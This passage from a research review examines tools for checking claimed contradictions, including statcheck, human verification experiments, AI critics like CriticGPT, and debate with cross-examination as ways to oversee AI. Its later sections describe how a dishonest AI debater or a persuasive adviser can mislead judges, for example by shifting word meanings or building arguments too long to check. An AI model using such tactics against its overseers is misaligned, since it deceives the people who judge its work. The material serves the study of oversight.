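- **One-sided tests.** A researcher who predicts the direction of an effect may report half the usual p-value. If that would explain the difference, statcheck searches the article for "one-tailed", "one-sided" or "directional", and accepts the result if it finds any of them. One mention anywhere in the article is enough, so the search can also excuse a real mistake.

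### The dispute over false alarms

Statcheck doesn't look for corrections for multiple testing. A researcher who runs many tests is likely to get some significant results by chance. One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, so with five tests a p-value of .02 becomes .10. If the paper reports the corrected value, statcheck recomputes .02 and flags a gross inconsistency, although the researcher was being careful. Psychologist Thomas Schmidt raised this problem in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016).

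By then the program was affecting named people. From late August 2016, a project used it to scan 50,000 psychology papers and posted the results on PubPeer, a website for discussing published research. In October, the German Psychological Society's *Statcheck scans full-text articles for statistical errors* (2016) objected that authors had no chance to check or answer the results before they appeared, and that false alarms were hard to remove afterwards. The society wanted researchers to stop using the program in papers and public postings until its error rates were clear.

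The developers, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, replied five days later in *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society* (2016). They wrote that the PubPeer postings were a separate project by Hartgerink, and that they had already compared the program with manual checks. Nobody had found a bug that noticeably changed their estimates for psychology as a whole. They also defended discussing errors publicly, because writing to authors privately had not led to any documented corrections.

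Both sides were partly right, because a false alarm matters more to the flagged paper's author than to an estimate for a whole field. In the manual comparison, statcheck flagged 56 of 775 results as inconsistent. Eleven of these were correct p-values that the researchers had adjusted for multiple testing, so about a fifth of the flags were false alarms for this reason alone. Removing them would lower the share of inconsistent results only from 7.2% to 5.8%.

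The 2015 paper argued that such corrections were rare, since only 96 of its 30,717 articles contained the word "Bonferroni". The developers acknowledged in a follow-up, *The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017), that corrections were more common than they had estimated, but showed that these did not explain the high error rates. They estimated that the program flags 85% to 100% of real inconsistencies (its sensitivity) and accepts 96% to 100% of consistent results (its specificity), depending on the settings.

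Schmidt calculated a sensitivity of only 52% from the same evaluation. The difference may be partly due to what each side counted. According to the statcheck website, the developers' accuracy figures cover results that the program extracted. In the manual comparison from 2015, it extracted 67.5% of the results. If errors are equally common among the results it missed, a sensitivity of 85% to 100% on extracted results means it catches 58% to 68% of all inconsistencies.

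*Fidelity of Statistical Reporting in 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies* (2020) reports similar results in a different field. Statcheck correctly flagged 29 completely reported tests, missed no errors and raised five false alarms, a precision of 85%. Three of the false alarms were due to corrections for multiple testing.

Statcheck misses many results because it can read only one style of reporting. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, tested it on 187 short strings. It did not detect "t(12)=1.2; p=.34", where a semicolon replaces the usual comma. It also misread some results, such as by treating R², a measure of how well a model fits the data, as chi-square. Böschen's conclusion that nobody should use statcheck to look for errors seems too strong. Böschen, who developed a competing extraction tool, wrote the strings to expose weaknesses, so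 they don't show how often the problems occur in real papers. But they do show that statcheck may flag nothing in a paper because it couldn't read the results.

If statcheck can read a paper, it confirms that three numbers don't fit together under the standard formula, but someone who knows the study has to decide whether that formula was the right one. The author can often do this quickly, which is a reason to run the program before publication. *Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline* compared more than 7,000 articles from two journals that used statcheck before publication and two similar journals that did not. Inconsistencies fell considerably more steeply in the journals that used it. However, the study measured whether the numbers agreed, not whether they were correct, so an author who made them agree by changing a correct number would also have contributed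 to the decline.

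## Whether cited evidence helps people check

A program can confirm that two quotations are genuine and that two figures differ, but a person usually has to decide whether the records contradict each other. Researchers have tested which ways of presenting evidence make people faster or more accurate. In most of these experiments, participants decide whether a cited text supports a statement, which is simpler than judging whether two records contradict each other.

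### Shorter citations

Guan timed three graduate students in computational linguistics as they checked statements from news summaries. Each student judged 765 statements, 255 from each of three systems. One system cited a whole passage for each statement, another cited shorter spans, and Guan's own system cited the even shorter spans it had stored for each individual claim. The students didn't know which system had written a statement, and Guan paid them by the hour so that they had no reason to rush.

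| Type of citation | Average length (tokens) | Mean time | Median time | Judged fully supported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passage | 95 | 31 s | 27 s | 68% |
| Spans | 34 | 14 s | 13 s | 82% |
| Spans for single claims | 22 | 9 s | 8 s | 89% |

In all three rows, checking took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds per cited token, so people probably saved time mostly because they had less to read. Guan acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of shortening the spans from the effect of linking them to single claims.

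The statements may also account for some of the difference, because each system wrote its own. Readers can stop as soon as they find support for a statement, but they have to read the whole citation to be sure there is none. The system with the most supported statements would therefore have had an advantage even if all the citations had been the same length.

Guan's system takes 65 seconds longer to write a summary than the system that cites passages, but saves a person 22 seconds on each statement they check. It therefore saves time overall if someone checks at least three statements. This calculation counts a second of computer time the same as a second of a person's time, so it probably understates the benefit.

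The 9 seconds would be a poor estimate for checking a claim of contradiction, because that also requires reading the surrounding text. The students could see only the cited text and were told to ignore anything the rest of the article might say.

### Quotations and paraphrases

An earlier experiment suggests that people check quotations faster than paraphrases. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024), 31 people checked answers to 480 questions. Some answers consisted mostly of quotations from the sources. Others paraphrased the same quotations, condensed them or added new information. The participants decided whether each sentence was fully supported by its citations.

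Paraphrasing the quotations increased checking time by over 40%. Readers only have to make sure that a quotation isn't out of context, whereas with a paraphrase they also have to compare its meaning with the original.

The answers that took longest to check were those GPT-4 had written without looking at any sources, with citations added afterwards by other software. They took three times as long to check as the quoted answers. They averaged 3.1 citations per sentence, compared with 1.2 for the quoted answers, which probably explains part of the difference. But the number of citations can't be the only cause, because answers from Google Gemini had one citation per sentence and still took longer to check than the quoted, paraphrased and condensed ones.

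Participants found the quoted answers less useful than the condensed ones, which were shorter and answered the question more directly. This drawback matters less for a claim of contradiction, which mainly serves to direct someone to two passages. A claim that quotes the passages should be quicker to check than one that summarizes them.

### Letting people decide when to stop

A short list of evidence is quick to read but may leave out something the checker needs. Alt and colleagues tested a ranked list as an alternative, with five computer science students and 100 claims from fact-checking datasets. In one version, a language model selected a fixed set of sentences, and the students had to decide from those alone. In the other, GPT-4o ranked all the available sentences, and the students read down the list until they felt able to decide.

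| | Fixed set | Ranked list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct decisions | 74% | 94% |
| Wrong decisions | 3% | 1% |
| Undecided | 23% | 5% |
| Average sentences read | 3.85 | 2.48 |
| Read more than necessary | 35% | 10% |

Almost all of the improvement came from students being undecided less often. The fixed sets often lacked a necessary sentence, and the students could not look for it. A system that showed a fixed set but also let people open the source might have done nearly as well. The experiment was also small, and it counted sentences rather than measuring time.

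Ranking works less well when a decision depends on several sentences together, and most contradictions need at least two. Alt and colleagues scored each ranking as 1/(1 + e), where e is the number of unnecessary sentences a person would read before having enough evidence. On their full benchmark of 1,000 claims, GPT-4o's average score was 0.94 for claims that needed one sentence, 0.73 for two, and 0.51 for three or more.

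The students could also rely on the list containing the answer, because the researchers had left out claims that FEVER's annotators labeled "not enough info". Someone checking a contradiction can't rely on this, because there may be no fact that reconciles the two passages. A ranking designed for contradictions could put the sentences most likely to reconcile the passages near the top, so that a checker could dismiss a false alarm early.

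### Wikipedia editors using CLAIRE

Semnani and colleagues tested whether CLAIRE helps people find contradictions. They built it into a browser extension that highlights suspicious facts in a Wikipedia article, explains the supposed inconsistency and links to the evidence. Eight experienced editors each spent 30 minutes looking for inconsistencies in one article with the extension, and 30 minutes on a different article without it. Without the extension, they could use search engines and chatbots.

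The editors found an average of 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with the extension, and seven of the eight said it made them more confident. Every article came from a pool of ten that the researchers had already confirmed to contain several inconsistencies. In an ordinary article, more of the highlighted facts would be false alarms, so the benefit would probably be smaller.

The study measured how many inconsistencies editors found, but not how long they spent on false alarms or how many false alarms they accepted. The editors' comments suggest that false alarms were a problem. One editor felt "very annoyed every time it was wrong". Another complained that the extension treated Palladian architecture as incompatible with Georgian and other styles, and so flagged every American building that an article listed as influenced by Palladian design.

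A third editor was impressed to see 126 inconsistencies within a few minutes. Looking at all of them in a 30-minute session would leave about 14 seconds for each. The 17 paid annotators who helped label WikiCollide spent an average of 6.5 minutes on each fact, even though CLAIRE had already gathered the evidence. That is more than 40 times as long as Guan's students took with the shortest citations. The annotators also had to give reasons for their decisions, and many of their facts were difficult, but the difference suggests that reading the quoted passages may be only a small part of the work.

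None of these four studies timed people judging the same claims of contradiction with different types of citation. An experiment in *eTracer* (2026) comes closer. Its 30 participants saw AI-written answers in three formats: beside the full source, with supporting sentences highlighted in green, or with contradicting sentences also highlighted in red. They then decided whether to use each sentence of the answer unchanged. Human annotators, not the system, supplied all the highlights, so the experiment tests whether people notice a conflict when the highlighting is right, but not whether they can recognize a false alarm.

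### When the AI is wrong

Highlighting evidence seems to save more time when the AI is right than when it is wrong. *PageGuide* (2026) describes a browser extension that highlights the evidence for an AI's answers on a web page. The extension reduced average checking time from 73 to 67 seconds, but for incorrect answers the time barely changed (76 and 77 seconds).

One possible reason is that highlights show what an answer is based on. That may be all the checker needs if the answer is right, but if it is wrong, the AI may have overlooked relevant text and so not highlighted it. Claims of contradiction probably have the same problem, because the fact that would reveal a false alarm is usually outside the two highlighted passages.

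People can also check quickly and still miss errors. In *HoT* (2025), a language model highlighted the facts in a question that it used in its reasoning, and people judged whether its answer was correct. The highlights cut their average time by nearly a quarter, to 47 seconds. With highlights, people accepted 84% of the right answers but rejected only 55% of the wrong ones, slightly more than the half they would have caught by guessing.

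Suppose someone checks 100 claims of contradiction with the same accuracy, and 50 of the claims are true. They would accept about 42 of the true claims and 23 of the false ones, so about 35% of the contradictions they confirmed would be false alarms. People might do better or worse with contradictions, but a "confirmed" label means little unless someone has measured how often checkers accept false claims.

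### Evidence that allows a real check

Researchers use the term "overreliance" for accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. Many experiments before 2023 found that explanations of the AI's output didn't reduce overreliance and sometimes increased it. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that an explanation helps people make decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer.

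Two examples show how highlighting the evidence for an AI's answer can help or mislead people checking it. In the first, the AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and the highlighted text includes that fact. If the source is reliable, the reader can accept the answer without looking further. In the second, the AI answers that a film review is positive and the highlighted text praises the special effects. The reviewer ends by calling the film terrible, so the highlights are accurate but misleading. Quotations from records can mislead in the same way.

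Fok and Weld listed 29 experiments in which an AI advised people and explained its advice. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in five of them, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, people working with the AI did no better than the stronger of the two alone. In the remaining three they did better, but they also did better when shown only the AI's answer and confidence, without an explanation. This pattern supports Fok and Weld's theory, but they classified the explanations after the results were known, which may have made the fit look better than it is.

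Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, expected people to weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of being right. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the right exit from a maze with the help of a simulated AI that sometimes made mistakes. If checking an explanation takes as much work as solving the maze, many people will trust the AI without checking.

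The results fit this account. In easy mazes, people overrelied on the AI just as often with an explanation as without one. In harder mazes, where an explanation saved more effort, it reduced overreliance, and the reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to follow. Overreliance also fell when the researchers offered more money for correct answers.

A path through a maze is unusually easy to check, since anyone can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. But Fok and Weld note that a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no valid path. Checking quotations is similarly limited, because a quotation that omits the word "not" can be enough to reject a claim of contradiction, but two accurate quotations aren't enough to confirm it.

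### Lack of time

If people check more when checking is easy, they should check less when they are short of time. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, asked 203 academic reviewers what made it hard to check whether a paper's citations support its statements. They could choose more than one answer:

| Difficulty | Share of reviewers |
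| --- | --- |
| Lack of time | 87.7% |
| Finding the exact statement in the source | 63.1% |
| Mental effort | 47.3% |
| Unfamiliar subject | 43.3% |
| No access to the source | 40.4% |
| Unclear why the author chose the source | 36.9% |

Fewer than one in twenty researchers invited by email completed the survey, so respondents may have been particularly interested in the subject. But the 12 reviewers Fang and colleagues interviewed described similar problems. They checked citations selectively, concentrating on those that mattered most to a paper's argument. Some avoided criticizing work outside their field.

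A short letter published in 1980 shows what can happen when few people check a cited source. It reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotics. Authors have cited it more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids aren't addictive. Fang and colleagues describe a 2017 analysis in which fewer than 20% of these citations mentioned that the letter covered only hospital patients. Anyone who opened the letter could have noticed this limitation.

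When Fang and colleagues asked what tools would help, 35.5% of reviewers wanted help finding the exact supporting passage. About half as many, 18.7%, wanted a tool to verify that the statement matched its source. Quotations given with their locations in the source would meet the more common request. They would do less for reviewers who don't know the subject, who may not understand the passage once they find it.

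### Showing the case for consistency

One way to help such people is to show them the case for consistency beside the case for contradiction. Semnani and colleagues did this for the annotators who labeled WikiCollide. After CLAIRE gathered its evidence, they prompted GPT-4o to argue once that the fact was inconsistent with the rest of Wikipedia and once that it was consistent. The annotators saw both arguments, the evidence, and the steps of CLAIRE's search.

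WikiCollide contains an example of when this might help. Wikipedia's article on beryllium gives the formula of the mineral chrysoberyl as Al2BeO4, while the article on chrysoberyl gives BeAl2O4. Someone who doesn't know chemistry could easily mistake the difference for an error. The formulas are consistent because both list two atoms of aluminum, one of beryllium and four of oxygen, just in a different order. Once someone points this out, anyone can confirm it by counting.

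Fok and Weld give a theoretical reason to expect a benefit from showing evidence for each possible answer. Suppose a maze has three exits and an AI recommends one as the closest. Showing the path to that exit doesn't help much, because the person still has to find the paths to the other two. They predict that showing the shortest path to each exit would help, since the person could then compare all three. Similarly, a checker who sees only the argument that two records contradict each other has to work out unaided how they might be consistent.

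They also suggest that showing evidence for and against each option could keep people from fixating on the AI's first answer, though it would give them more to read and think about. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with other ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice, such as having them wait for an explanation. These methods reduced overreliance but made people reject more of the AI's correct advice. If showing both kinds of evidence had the same effect, checkers would dismiss more false alarms but also more real contradictions.

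Semnani and colleagues didn't compare two-sided reports with one-sided ones, so their study doesn't show whether the second argument made annotators more accurate or just added to the 6.5 minutes. A model told to argue for consistency will also usually produce an argument, even when the contradiction is real. Sami and colleagues suspected a similar problem when their judging model did worse with extra evidence.

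A report could reduce this risk by separating reconciling facts that the AI has found from those it has only guessed at. In the office chair example, the chairs may have waited at the loading dock, but confirming that requires a record of when they left it. If the AI has found that record, the report should quote it so that the checker can examine it like the other two quotations. If not, the report should call the explanation a guess and name the record that would confirm it.

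Even good arguments on both sides can't settle a case that depends on how strict the checker should be. In an example from Semnani and colleagues, one passage gives a population as 4.8 million and another gives it as 5 million. The passages conflict if the figures must match exactly, but not if rounding is acceptable. The researchers gave their annotators explicit guidelines for such cases so that the label would not depend on who read the passages.

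## A second AI as critic or opponent

A second AI can examine a claim of contradiction before a person spends time on it. It can act as a critic, which reviews the claim and discards it if it seems weak, or as an opponent, which argues that the two records agree while a judge decides which side is right. Most of the evidence on critics comes from computer code and exam questions, and most of the evidence on opponents comes from questions about short stories, so neither set of evidence applies directly to records.

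### Early critics

In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues trained a model to write critiques of text summaries. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to programming. Its critic, CriticGPT, which is based on OpenAI's GPT-4, takes a question and the program ChatGPT wrote in answer, quotes the lines it flags as faulty and comments on each. A claim of contradiction has a similar form, with quoted passages and an explanation of what is wrong.

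To create training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs and described each one. They had to confirm that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, so that the bugs would not be too easy. They then rated several critiques of each altered program. A separate reward model learned to predict these ratings, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

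Critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse. The researchers suspect this is because raters agreed less about which critique was better when they had no known bug to check the critiques against. A critic that checks claims of contradiction might also learn best from documents with planted errors, such as those in FIND.

CriticGPT caught far more of the bugs inserted into code than contractors who reviewed the same code. The contractors had a median of five years of Python experience and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. For naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The contractors fell short mainly because they made fewer comments, and partly because they did not know some of the libraries.

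These results are from 2024, and newer models are much better at reading code. But the programs were short, and McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs spread over many lines, which would be the closest equivalent to a contradiction between two distant passages.

### Missed errors and invented ones

Critics face the same tradeoff between precision and recall as systems that look for contradictions. McAleese and colleagues found that the models that invented bugs most often were also the most likely to catch real ones. They built a search method to control this tradeoff:

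1. The system forces the critic to begin by quoting part of the program, and generates four versions of the comment that follows.
2. The reward model scores the four versions and the system keeps the best two.
3. The system makes the critic add another quotation and comment to each of these, again in four versions, and keeps the best two of the eight.
4. After four rounds, the system has produced 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques. It chooses the one with the highest final score.

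The final score is:

final score = reward + λ × (number of quoted passages)

The number λ sets how much the system favors longer critiques. Suppose one critique has two comments and a reward of 1.0, while another has five and a reward of 0.4. If λ is 0.1, their final scores are 1.2 and 0.9, so the system picks the short critique. If λ is 0.3, the scores are 1.6 and 1.9, and it picks the long one.

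Changing λ doesn't require retraining the critic. A system that looks for contradictions could use the same method, with a high λ for a safety investigation, where missing a contradiction could be disastrous, and a low λ for routine proofreading. McAleese and colleagues did not find the best balance even for their own purpose, because they would have had to repeat the whole training process at each setting.

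### People working with a critic

In another experiment, contractors started from a critique that CriticGPT had written and could keep, edit, delete or add comments. They often deleted comments and less often added new ones. Their critiques were much more thorough than those of contractors working alone, and caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did. They removed some of the imaginary or trivial problems CriticGPT had raised but let others through, so they reported fewer of these than CriticGPT but more than the unaided contractors.

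McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique beside it. In 24% of these cases, the person agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating.

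The critic may have selected answers that were worse, helped people notice faults, or persuaded some of them to accept faults that weren't there. The comparison can't separate these effects. The last is a real possibility because people tend to accept wrong advice from an AI.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A critic can correctly reject a claim of contradiction but give a false reason. For example, it might say that two revenue figures differ because of rounding when they cover different years. The checker would then record the wrong explanation for the difference, and the critic might excuse another pair of figures that does conflict.

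Recchia and colleagues point out that most research on AI-assisted checking measures only whether the judge accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. To test whether a critic finds the actual flaw, they built five datasets covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language with a grammar based on logic. Each dataset has long solutions that experts either confirmed as correct or marked with the specific error. Experts did better than the best models of the time on some tasks.

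A test of AI critics on claimed contradictions could include the reason each false claim is false, and count a rejection as correct only if the critic names the fact that reconciles the two records.

### Reviewing a critique

A claim that two records contradict each other is a critique of the records, so a model that reviews the claim is writing a critique of a critique. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether critiquing a critique is easier than writing the original one. In the study, 32 university graduates worked on multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams, 64 per test. Some people answered the questions directly. Others saw two of these answers, with their reasoning, and wrote a critique that ended in their own answer. Others also saw two of the critiques and did the same.

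The table shows average accuracy and time at each stage. The last column shows the accuracy of a majority vote among five direct answers, which takes about as much total work as one critique of critiques and the steps leading to it.

| Test | Direct answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Vote of five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English reading | 49%, 18 min | 58%, 17 min | 61%, 16 min | 56% |
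| Mathematics | 66%, 15 min | 83%, 15 min | 91%, 15 min | 82% |
| Chinese reading | 72%, 18 min | 79%, 14 min | 84%, 10 min | 80% |
| Figure puzzles | 65%, 17 min | 75%, 16 min | 80%, 15 min | 78% |
| Civil service exam | 70%, 16 min | 84%, 15 min | 86%, 13 min | 84% |

Accuracy rose at every stage, and on most tests people also took less time. But part of the improvement came from combining several people's work. On the figure puzzles, critiques of critiques beat the vote by only one question out of 64. On the Chinese reading test, a vote among ordinary critiques did as well as critiques of critiques for the same total effort.

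Total effort matters less if an AI does the early stages, because a person then spends time only on the last one. Wen and colleagues tested this with two sizes of Qwen2.5, a model from 2024, on questions that were difficult for the participants. On an English test, people answered 34% correctly on their own. When they critiqued two answers from the larger model, they got 67% right, and their average time fell from 22 to 17 minutes. However, the model's answers were 66% accurate, so people improved on them very little.

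Across both tests and both model sizes, people's accuracy ranged from 1.6 points below to 8.6 points above that of the AI output they reviewed. Adding another level of critique sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

### Errors that two models share

A second model is useful only if it notices mistakes that the first one made. Wen and colleagues also had models critique their own answers to difficult questions, and recorded how often the critique reached the right answer:

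| Answers shown to the critic | Gemma2 9B | Qwen2.5 14B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 64.3% | 98.4% |
| One right, one wrong | 42.3% | 55.5% |
| Both wrong | 13.6% | 1.1% |

When both answers were wrong, Qwen almost never recovered. These were probably the hardest questions, which explains some of the failures. But on three of the tests, Qwen got 22% to 32% of the difficult questions right when it answered from scratch, so reading two wrong answers probably lowered its accuracy. Both models are small and old by current standards, and each reviewed its own work, so the experiment doesn't show how often two different models make the same mistake.

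An invented example shows why shared mistakes matter. An AI claims to have found 100 contradictions, of which 50 are real. Each reviewer accepts 90% of the real ones and 20% of the false ones, and a claim survives only if every reviewer accepts it. In one version, the reviewers make mistakes independently. In the other, every reviewer wrongly accepts the same 20 false claims, perhaps because those claims depend on a definition none of the models has seen.

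| Reviewers | Real claims left | False claims left, independent mistakes | Precision | False claims left, shared mistakes | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50 | 50% |
| 1 | 45 | 10 | 82% | 26 | 63% |
| 2 | 40.5 | 2 | 95% | 21.2 | 66% |
| 3 | 36.5 | 0.4 | 99% | 20.2 | 64% |

In general, if a system starts with F false claims, a share s of them fools every reviewer, and each reviewer accepts a share a of the rest, the number left after k reviewers is:

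F × (s + (1 − s)aᵏ)

This can never fall below sF. Three reviewers remove nearly all the false claims if their mistakes are independent. If they share mistakes, the third reviewer lowers precision because it rejects more real claims than false ones. A team that assumed independence would expect 99% precision and get 64%.

Using a model from a different company may reduce shared mistakes, but models learn from much of the same text. Another remedy is to give the reviewer information that the first model lacked. McAleese and colleagues note that models have corrected their own work more successfully with extra information than by simply reconsidering it. Sami and colleagues' policy pipeline likewise made far fewer false claims when the final model could also read the surrounding clauses.

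Given the Qwen result, the reviewer could also read both records and say whether they agree before it sees the first model's explanation, so that a mistaken explanation can't influence its reading.

### Why contradictions suit an opponent

A claim that two records contradict each other implies that no fact reconciles them, so an opponent can defeat the claim by finding one that does. If the opponent quotes that fact, the judge only has to decide whether it reconciles the records. In the FIND paper, for example, an opponent could quote the caption that explains the mismatched percentages. A critic could also find this caption, but a critic that has to give a balanced verdict may stop looking once the claim seems plausible. An opponent has a reason to keep looking, because it gets a higher score if it finds a reconciling fact.

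A debate about the office chairs could go as follows:

1. One model claims that the log and the email give different arrival dates. It quotes both and lists its assumptions.
2. The opponent searches for a reconciling fact. It finds a maintenance ticket that reads "moved 40 chairs from dock 2 to office, 18 May".
3. The first model may reply, for instance by showing that the ticket refers to a different order.
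4. The judge decides whether the ticket explains the difference.

If the opponent finds no fact that reconciles the records, that is also evidence that they contradict each other, but its strength depends on how well the opponent searches. Suppose half of all claimed contradictions are false, and the opponent finds the reconciling fact for 80% of the false claims and never rebuts a true one. A claim it can't rebut is then 83% likely to be true. If it finds the reconciling fact for only half of the false claims, the figure drops to 67%.

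An opponent that is rewarded whenever the judge dismisses a claimed contradiction will also argue against real ones, so the judge should count only facts that the opponent can quote and that reconcile the two records. The judge should also be able to leave a case open. Wen and colleagues note that a debate forces the judge to pick a side, whereas someone writing a critique can reject both.

### What debate experiments have found

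In Khan and colleagues' debates, the judges saw only checked quotations from a story and two models' arguments about it. For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer half the time. Both arrangements had three rounds and a total limit of 900 words. A third group saw only the question and the two possible answers.

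| | AI judges | Human judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Human judges' errors fell from 22% to 12% when a debate replaced a single adviser. Their confidence was also a better guide to whether they were right, so an organization checking records could send an expert only the cases where its judges were unsure.

The experiment's conditions favored debate in several ways. The researchers used only questions with an unambiguous answer, and kept the best 21 of 30 human judges, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions. The AI judges also had biases, such as favoring a debater because of its position in the transcript. To reduce this effect, the researchers ran each judgment twice, reversing the order of the debaters.

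The judges also had less information than someone checking a claim of contradiction, who can usually open both records. A debate might therefore help the checker less. An AI judge was right 92.5% of the time when it could read the whole story, compared with 76% when it followed a debate.

Kenton and colleagues ran a broader study in 2024, with tasks that included mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. Recchia and colleagues report that debate generally did better than a single adviser in this study, while Wen and colleagues say the study found limited benefits. Both descriptions may be accurate, because debate can be much better than a one-sided adviser and still not much better than a judge working alone.

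### Persuasive falsehoods

Training an AI to be convincing could make its false claims harder to reject. Khan and colleagues tested this by generating several versions of each argument and using the one that another model rated most persuasive. When a single AI advised the judge, greater persuasiveness made judges less accurate, because the adviser improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones. Judges became more accurate when two AIs debated and both were more persuasive. More persuasive debaters gained a larger advantage from arguing for the truth, presumably because a skilled opponent could expose their false arguments.

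A claim of contradiction given to a checker without a rebuttal is like advice from a single adviser. Making such claims more fluent and confident may therefore do harm unless the process also supplies counterarguments. About half of the extra claims that GPT-5 made on FIND were not real inconsistencies, so a checker faces roughly the same mixture of true and false arguments as Khan's judges did. The comparison is inexact because an AI that searches for contradictions usually isn't trying to defend falsehoods.

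Debate may also favor the answer that is easier to defend over the one that is more likely to be true. Recchia and colleagues give the example of predicting the next word in a document. A model may be right about which word is most likely because it has absorbed many subtle patterns, but if it can't explain them, it could lose to a rival with a simpler argument for a different word. Similarly, a model might correctly infer from the style of two archived letters that different people named J. Smith wrote them. If it can't point to a fact that shows this, it may lose to a model that points out that the names match.

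### Cross-examination

A debater can also avoid defeat by changing the meaning of a word. Suppose a debater claims that there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). It argues that there are three primes between 0 and 5, and two between 5 and 10. It lists 2, 3 and 5 when challenged on the first part, and 5 and 7 when challenged on the second. Each answer is defensible on its own, but together they count 5 twice.

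Cross-examination is a debate rule that prevents this by letting one side question separate copies of the other debater, which can't communicate and haven't seen how the argument developed later. Here it would ask whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copies consistently answer yes, the total is wrong because it counts 5 twice. If they consistently answer no, the second part is wrong because 7 is the only prime left. If their answers differ, the opponent can show them to the judge, and the inconsistency counts against the debater.

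In that last case, the judge has to confirm an unusually simple contradiction. The two answers come from copies of the same model responding to the same question about the same statement, so most of the linking assumptions that make records hard to compare hold by design. The judge still has to read the answers sensibly, since one copy might say "dog" and another "canine". A debater could also ask a question so obscure that even honest copies would disagree.

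The same technique could test a claim of contradiction. In the chair example, the model might say the chairs "arrived" on 12 May according to the log and 18 May according to the email. A program could show one copy of the model only the log and another only the email, and ask each what "arrived" means. If one answers "reached the loading dock" and the other "reached the office", the model has used one word for two events.

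### Explaining an inconsistent statement in court

Courts have a related procedure for human witnesses. When a witness's testimony conflicts with something the witness said earlier, a lawyer may want to prove the earlier statement with outside evidence, such as a letter or another witness. Under Rule 613(b) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence (official text of December 1, 2024, printed by the U.S. House of Representatives), a court normally may not admit such evidence until the witness has had "an opportunity to explain or deny the statement" and the other side has had a chance to question the witness about it.

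Before the 2024 amendment, a witness's explanation of an inconsistent statement could come after the evidence of it. The committee note in *Rule 613. Witness's Prior Statement* gives several reasons for changing the order. The witness might no longer be available, the lawyers might disagree about who should recall the witness, and recalling a witness only for an explanation could waste time. A witness who is asked first might also admit the inconsistency, which can make further proof unnecessary. Judges can still make exceptions, for instance when a lawyer discovers the earlier statement only after the witness has testified.

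A claim of contradiction can fail because a quotation is wrong or because another fact reconciles the records. A witness who denies the statement is raising the first possibility, and one who explains it is raising the second. If a record's author is available, asking them may be quicker than searching the archive. The office manager, for example, could probably say whether the chairs had been waiting at the dock. The German Psychological Society wanted authors to have a similar chance to respond to statcheck's results.

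Rule 613(a) resembles cross-examination in debate, because a lawyer can question a witness about an earlier statement without first showing it to the witness. The witness then has less opportunity to make the answer fit the statement. The lawyer must show the statement to the other side's attorney on request, which offers some protection against misquotation.

In a debate between AIs, inconsistent answers count against the debater. Applying the same rule to a human witness would be unfair, because honest people often change details between interviews, as the refugees from Kosovo and Bosnia did.

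The law also treats whether two statements conflict separately from which one to believe. Rule 801 previously allowed a witness's earlier inconsistent statement to serve as proof of what it said only if the witness had made it under oath at a formal proceeding, according to AAJ's *Proposed Amendments to Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(1)(A)* (2024), an information sheet from an American association of trial lawyers. In April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) ordered an amendment that drops this condition, effective December 1, 2026. The witness must still testify and be open to cross-examination about the statement.

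### Arguments too long to check

Debate works only if the opponent can find the flaw in a false argument. A long argument can contain a flaw that neither side can locate, even when the opponent has good reason to believe the conclusion is wrong.

In arithmetic, for example, quick tests can show that a very large number is not prime without finding any of its factors. A dishonest debater could claim that such a number has no factors from 2 up to some value X, and none between X and the number itself. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but may have no practical way to discover which. The dishonest debater can reply that the test must contain a mistake somewhere, and the judge then hears two similar, vague accusations.

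Something similar could happen if an AI claims that a company's ledger contradicts its reported cash balance. Suppose the claim depends on 1,000 small decisions about which entries are duplicates, are in another currency or belong to the previous year. If just one is wrong and the judge checks 50 at random, the chance of finding the mistake is only 5%. Checking the other 950 would take most of the work that the debate was supposed to avoid.

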